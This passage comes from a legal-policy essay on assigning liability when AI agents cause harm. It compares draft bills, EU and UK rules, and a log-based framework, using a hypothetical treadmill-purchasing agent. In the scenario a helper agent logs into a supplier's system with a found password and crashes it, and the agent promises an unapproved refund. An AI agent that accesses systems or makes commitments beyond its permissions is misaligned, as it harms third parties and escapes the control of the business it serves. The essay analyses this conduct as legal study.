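The full version would need many participants because each jury produces only one verdict. By a standard calculation, which Carro and Lagnado also used, researchers need 64 verdicts per wording, or 384 people in juries of six, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the restaurant fire. Detecting an effect half as large would require about 1,500 people per wording. A smaller first step would be to rerun Nguyen and colleagues' deletion story with individual jurors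 and change one sentence, so that half of them read that the company's software classified the old data as irrelevant and deleted it.

If the wording changed verdicts only when jurors heard one side, the opposing lawyer's arguments would probably be enough protection. If it still changed verdicts after jurors had heard both sides and studied the log, judges would have a good reason to warn juries about it. The deployer would have a reason to say that the agent acted on its own, and the developer a reason to avoid saying so, if that wording shifted fault from the deployer to the developer, as in the art experiment.

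## Drafting choices tested on an agent that runs for weeks

Legislators can write rules whose result does not depend on how a witness describes the agent, so they do not have to wait for a better jury experiment. A hypothetical case helps to compare possible wordings.

A chain of 30 gyms wants to replace its treadmills. It uses a purchasing agent sold by a small software vendor and running on a large developer's model. On 1 March 2027 the chain's purchasing manager tells the agent to buy 300 treadmills for less than $2 million within six weeks, and to sell the old ones.

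| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The task starts. The agent must ask before paying anyone more than $50,000, but not before logging in to a system or making a promise. |
| 8 March | The agent starts five helper agents to research suppliers. |
| 19 March | The agent's daily summary mentions that a helper has found a password for a supplier's order system. Nobody at the chain opens the summary. |
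| 22 March | The helper logs in to see what discounts other customers get. Its thousands of queries crash the system for two days, and the supplier loses $400,000 in repairs and missed sales. |
| 2 April | The agent sells 60 old treadmills to a hotel group for $90,000 and promises a full refund on request within 60 days. Nobody at the chain approved this. |
| 3 May | The hotel group asks for its money back. |

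Four companies made mistakes before the crash. The supplier had left the password in a manual on its website. The model's developer knew from tests that the model sometimes used passwords it came across, and warned the vendor. The vendor read the warning but did not make its agent ask before logging in. The chain ignored the daily summaries.

### Five tests for a wording

A good rule for this case would pass five tests:

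1. It names a person, meaning a human or a company that the victim can sue.
2. It does not require a court to find out what the agent wanted, knew or intended.
3. It gives the same answer as agents become more autonomous.
4. It depends on facts that records can prove, such as who started the task and what permissions the agent had.
5. It lets a court divide responsibility among several parties.

The autonomy test matters most for long tasks. The supplier loses $400,000 whether the manager ordered the log-in, approved it when the helper suggested it, or knew nothing about it. If the chain pays only when the manager ordered it, the chain can reduce its liability by supervising less. The test applies to compensation and not punishment, because a manager who orders a break-in deserves a penalty that a manager who only asked for treadmills does not.

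### Responsibility by role

A rule can attach responsibility to a role instead of an act, as British law does for self-driving cars. According to the think tank interface, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge", roughly the person in the driving seat, from criminal liability while the car is in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is instead responsible for offences that result from "the way the vehicle drives". If a car runs a red light while its user-in-charge is reading a book, responsibility depends on whether self-driving mode was on. That can be checked in the car's data, without asking whether the car decided to ignore the light.

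This approach is harder to apply to a purchasing agent. A car in self-driving mode only drives, but the gym chain's agent searches, logs in, buys, sells and starts helpers. The manager was in charge of payments over $50,000 and almost nothing else. A drafter could therefore assign the role separately for each kind of act. The chain would answer for acts that needed its approval, and the vendor for acts the agent could perform without asking. The permission settings would show which acts needed approval.

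The vendor might respond by writing in its manual that customers must supervise the agent at all times, although constant supervision would defeat the purpose of buying an agent that runs for six weeks. The rule should therefore depend on what the agent could do without approval, whatever the vendor calls that mode. The drafter would also have to extend the rule to cover compensation for victims, since protecting users from prosecution doesn't provide it.

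### Products that keep learning

Strict product liability falls on the manufacturer, but the claimant must also prove a defect. If a court considers only the product as sold, the vendor can argue that its agent had not yet used a stranger's password. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this argument harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 7(2), under which a court assessing a defect considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale.

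The helper may have used the password because the agent had written in its notes in earlier weeks that direct methods worked. The vendor could argue that storing notes is not learning, since the model's weights stayed the same. But customers are supposed to run this agent for weeks using its own notes, so the supplier could rely on foreseeable use instead. Neither argument requires a finding about what the helper wanted.

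The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle, because product liability traditionally covers injury and damage to people's property, so a company that has lost sales may have no claim. The EU proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

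The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model bill for American states that settles some of these roles in advance. The bill would treat frontier AI models as products and their developers as the manufacturers, unless a third party had "substantially altered" the model. In the treadmill case, the vendor gave the model tools and instructions but did not retrain it, so the developer would probably still be the manufacturer.

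The bill also authorises joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the full award from any one responsible party. Suppose a court finds the vendor 40 per cent responsible for the crash, the chain 30 per cent, the developer 10 per cent and the supplier itself 20 per cent. The supplier is entitled to $320,000. If each party owes only its own share and the vendor goes bankrupt, the supplier cannot collect the vendor's $160,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the whole $320,000 from the chain or the developer, and whichever pays bears the risk that the vendor cannot contribute.

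### American bills on developers' liability

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That policy works only if the law gives victims someone to sue. In the same report, law professor Gabriel Weil warned that current law might hold nobody liable if an AI agent did something for which a human could be prosecuted.

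In November 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a later discussion draft as holding developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". Under the draft as described, developers are liable even though the wording attributes the actions to their models.

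The word "unintended" would cause more trouble if the final text used it without saying whose intention counts. If it means that the developer did not intend the act, the developer might have to pay even when a criminal had ordered its model to break into a bank. If it means that nobody intended the act, the supplier would have to prove that the gym chain's manager did not intend the log-in, and the developer would have a reason to argue that the manager did. If a court took it to mean the model's own intention, the court would have to decide what, if anything, the model intended. A drafter could avoid these problems by writing "actions that neither the developer nor the user instructed the model to take", because a court could check the records for instructions.

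The phrase "their models" also excludes other companies' models. If one of the helpers had run on another company's model, the supplier would first have to find out which helper crashed the system.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and the sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections. Such penalties normally go to the government, so the supplier would depend on the liability rule for compensation. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027 and the liability rule were among those measures, the rule would take effect more than a year too late for the treadmill case.

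Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible under the act even if they had taken reasonable care. He describes a narrower bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, which would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The narrower bill might not help the supplier, because reading a password in a manual takes no hacking skill.

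The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers for harm "to business or consumer", so its wording at least allows for a claimant like the supplier. A 2026 draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn repeats those headings. Separate sections let a legislature set different duties for developers and deployers, but a vendor that builds an agent and also runs it for customers may be both.

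### What English law leaves open

England has no special rule for AI agents, so the supplier would have to rely on general principles. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied them to AI in a July 2026 statement. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that contract "will generally be the primary basis" for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. The vendor, the developer and the chain can therefore agree in advance who pays for an intrusion.

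The supplier never signed those agreements, and Slaughter and May points out that these issues become harder where there is no contract. The Taskforce also excluded several relevant subjects. Whittaker lists AI contract formation, which would decide the hotel group's refund, and data protection, which might matter if the helper read personal data in the supplier's customer records.

The supplier would sue in negligence for the $400,000. The Taskforce thinks that a "developer and/or deployer" is highly likely to be liable for foreseeable kinds of autonomous act, but "and/or" leaves unclear how the two should divide liability. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce thinks much will depend on the level of autonomy and the supervision that someone exercised "or should have" exercised. There is no settled standard of supervision for an agent that runs for six weeks. Reading a daily summary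 seems a modest requirement, but having to read every message between the agent and its five helpers would remove the benefit of using them.

The Taskforce distinguishes an AI system's autonomous act from a crime by an outsider. In an example reported by Freshfields, a knife manufacturer is generally not liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The gym chain cannot escape liability simply by arguing that its AI agent also decided independently. This is the right result under the autonomy test, although the exception for unforeseeable acts may cover more cases as agents find stranger ways to finish their tasks.

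Developers of general-purpose models have more protection. Bristows, writing about a draft of the statement, reports that they are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses that a company further down the supply chain had not tested enough. A vendor's poor testing could therefore help the developer, even though the developer may be best able to run the tests. The developer's own warning weakens this defence in the treadmill case because it proves the developer foresaw the behaviour.

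Causation becomes difficult to prove when agents from unrelated companies are involved. Suppose another customer's agent was also querying the order system on 22 March, and nobody can tell whose queries crashed it. The supplier might be unable to meet the "but for" test against either company. Whittaker reports that an addition to the final statement lets a court ask instead whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. The supplier does not need this rule for the chain's own five helpers, because the same companies are behind all of them.

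If every company had been careful, the supplier would probably recover nothing. British product liability mainly covers AI inside physical products. Otherwise, in the Taskforce's words (quoted by Freshfields), "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

### Interaction types in "Acting with AI"

Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that American courts examine how a person and an AI agent planned a task together, and use the agent's log to find where the plan went wrong. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act jointly when their plans fit together and each responds to the other. Yao thinks current AI systems only behave as if they shared plans with people, and that users supervise them less as a result.

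Under this framework, a court would distinguish three types of interaction:

- **Pure tool use.** The person controls every step, as with a calculator. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- **Collaborative planning.** Either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, or the AI recommends something and the person does it. Yao compares the agent that chooses the steps to an independent contractor, and the AI that gives recommendations to a professional's expert consultant.
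- **Autonomous drift.** The agent replaces the person's goal with another one without checking. The comparison here is with an employee who abandons a delivery round to run a private errand, which ends the employer's vicarious liability. The developer would then be strictly liable for a design that allowed the drift.

One of Yao's examples closely resembles the treadmill case. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the goal but not this way of reaching it, so the example counts as collaborative planning. The companies behind the agent may be liable if they let it make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

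A court would classify a harmful step by using the log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of stated sub-goals or actions connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent do something risky, such as affecting a third party or making a legal commitment, without asking first? On 22 March the manager's goal was to get cheap treadmills, and the helper entered the supplier's system to look for discounts it could use to negotiate a lower price. It had no permission to do so and did not ask. The intrusion is therefore collaborative planning gone wrong, not drift. The refund promise is too, because the agent made it to sell the old machines.

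The comparison with a contractor helps the supplier less than it first appears. A human contractor who breaks into a supplier's system can be sued, but an AI agent cannot, so under the framework somebody else has to pay. Yao compares the developer to a company that equipped a contractor with dangerous tools. A court could accept this and still require proof that the equipment was defective or that the company was careless. The comparison also gives users a reason to write vague instructions, because a gym chain that writes ten pages of limits looks more like an employer than one that writes a single sentence. Yao partly addresses this by increasing a user's share of the blame if the user knowingly gave the agent broad freedom.

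The line between collaborative planning and drift would also give the supplier a reason to argue that the helper had adopted a goal of its own, because drift leads to strict liability. The court would use the log, not the model's mind, to decide whether it had, but the agent generated the text of the sub-goals in the log, and they may not explain what it did.

Yao would penalise whoever fails to keep the log. Suppose the vendor deletes the helpers' logs after seven days to save money, and the supplier's lawyer first writes to the vendor on 5 April. The court could presume that the missing log would have hurt the vendor's case, or require the vendor to prove that its agent had worked safely. This seems fair, because the supplier had no control over the logging. It also gives the vendor a reason to keep records that may be used against it.

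Developers would also have to make agents ask before high-risk acts, disclose uncertainty and periodically check that they are still pursuing the user's goal. Yao accepts that people may get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them. If the treadmill agent had asked the manager to approve forty actions a day, the manager might have approved the log-in without noticing it. The vendor would then use the manager's logged approval to shift responsibility to the chain. A court should therefore consider how many requests the manager received and how clearly each described the risk.

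### Seven wordings applied to the treadmill case

In the table, each rule is assumed to apply to the case. The supplier wants $400,000 for the crash, and the hotel group wants its $90,000 back.

| Wording | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty that depends on a "decision" about a person | Nobody | A decision about something like a loan or a job | The agent made no such decision about anyone |
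| "Whoever intentionally accesses" a computer | Probably nobody | A person meant to enter the supplier's system | Liability disappears as the agent chooses more for itself |
| Contract attribution to the person who uses the system | The gym chain, but only the $90,000 | The chain used the agent to sell treadmills, and the agent promised a refund | The supplier has no contract claim for the intrusion |
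| A bar on the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Any of the chain, vendor and developer that was careless | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | It creates no claim, and defendants may still call the log-in unforeseeable |
| Conduct that would be a crime "if committed by a human" | Nobody, unless another clause names a payer | A human who did the same would have committed a crime | The court has to imagine what that human knew |
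| A role-based duty for acts without approval | The vendor, or another company named in the rule | The agent caused the loss by an act it could perform without asking | Companies may dispute who holds the role |
| Strict product liability | The developer or the vendor | A defect that caused the loss | Financial loss may not count, and a defect may be hard to prove |

Contract attribution works best among the existing rules. It makes the chain responsible without any finding about the agent's intentions, and the result is the same whether the manager or the agent thought of the refund. The hotel group only has to produce the agent's message and show that the agent was selling for the chain. The chain might avoid paying if the hotel group should have realised that the offer was a mistake, but a 60-day refund is an ordinary sales term.

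The bar on the autonomy defence lets a court divide fault, but it leaves the supplier with the expense of proving that somebody was careless. Under the role-based duty, the supplier would not have to prove carelessness, and much of the proof it does need would be in the vendor's permission settings and its own access records. Whether a court could still divide fault depends on the drafting. If a clause made the vendor solely responsible, the court could not take into account the chain's unread summaries or the supplier's published password.

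### Objections to strict and role-based rules

A single $400,000 claim could put a vendor with five employees out of business but would barely affect the model's large developer. Strict rules might therefore leave the market to the biggest companies. Blycha and colleagues also worry that deployers may avoid using agents at all if the law makes them strictly liable before they have practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

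Lawmakers can answer this objection by choosing a defendant that can afford to pay. In a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) makes only frontier developers strictly liable and voids contracts that force others to indemnify them. A large developer could not use its standard terms to shift the liability to a small vendor. Insurance would help too, and Yao suggests lower premiums for agents that ask before high-risk acts and keep good logs. Insurers will need some years of claims before they can price coverage for a six-week agent accurately, so early premiums may be high. But if the vendor is spared, the loss falls on the supplier, which may also have just five employees.

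Strict liability for developers may also make users careless. If the developer always pays, the gym chain has little reason to read its daily summaries. The rule can address this by letting the developer recover a share from the chain after paying the supplier. In the earlier example, the chain's 30 per cent share came to $120,000, which should be enough to persuade a manager to read a one-page summary each day.

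Ordinary negligence, by contrast, may demand too little of developers. An article in Noema argues that developers are liable under current American law only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A developer that had done all the standard testing would probably escape liability for a scam even if its engineers had known that the safeguards would probably fail. In the treadmill case, if no developer yet trains its models to ignore passwords they come across, a court may not consider it careless to omit this training. Strict liability gives developers a reason to invent the precaution before it becomes standard. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the related problem of risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate, which the victim bears under negligence.

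The objection about disputed roles is harder to answer. The developer may claim that the vendor altered its model, the vendor may claim that the chain chose unsafe settings, and the chain may respond that the agent ran on the vendor's servers. A six-week task gives them more to dispute, since any of them may have changed something during it. Joint and several liability protects the supplier from much of this, because the supplier can collect from one company and leave the rest to argue about their shares. The supplier still has to prove that this company is one of those responsible.

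Registration could settle that point before any harm occurs. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that links each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Their definition of an AI agent includes one created by another agent, so a rule that used it would cover the helpers. A register would do little about unregistered agents, whose owners are probably the hardest for a victim to identify. Other companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but the supplier's order system accepted a password without checking who was using it.

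### A possible clause on intrusions

A legislature that accepted these replies might write this rule for intrusions: "A business that puts an AI agent to work must compensate the owner of any password-protected computer system that the agent, or any agent it starts, enters without the owner's permission. The business may recover a share from any other company whose carelessness contributed to the loss. A court may reduce the compensation if the owner was careless."

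The gym chain would pay the supplier $320,000, after a 20 per cent reduction because the password had been published. It would recover $160,000 from the vendor and $40,000 from the developer, and bear the remaining $120,000. The verb "enters" is agentive, but the sentence makes the business liable, and nobody has to determine what the helper intended. The manager would not be personally liable. If the manager had ordered the log-in, the chain might recover less from the vendor and the developer, but the result would otherwise be the same.

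Making the deployer pay first is practical because the supplier can trace the log-in to the chain's account more easily than it can work out who built which part of the agent. The disadvantage is that the chain cannot retrain the model. Its right to recover a share from the developer and the vendor gives them some reason to improve the model, but only if the chain can prove that they were careless. The SAFE AI Act would make developers directly liable, which creates a stronger incentive but leaves the victim to find out who developed the model.

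The drafter would also have to define "permission". If breaking a website's terms of service counted as entering without permission, a business might be strictly liable because its agent read a price list through a customer's own account. Limiting the rule to systems where the agent had no valid account would avoid this. "Any agent it starts" covers the five helpers, but perhaps not an agent that the purchasing agent hires from another company, so the drafter should add "or hires".
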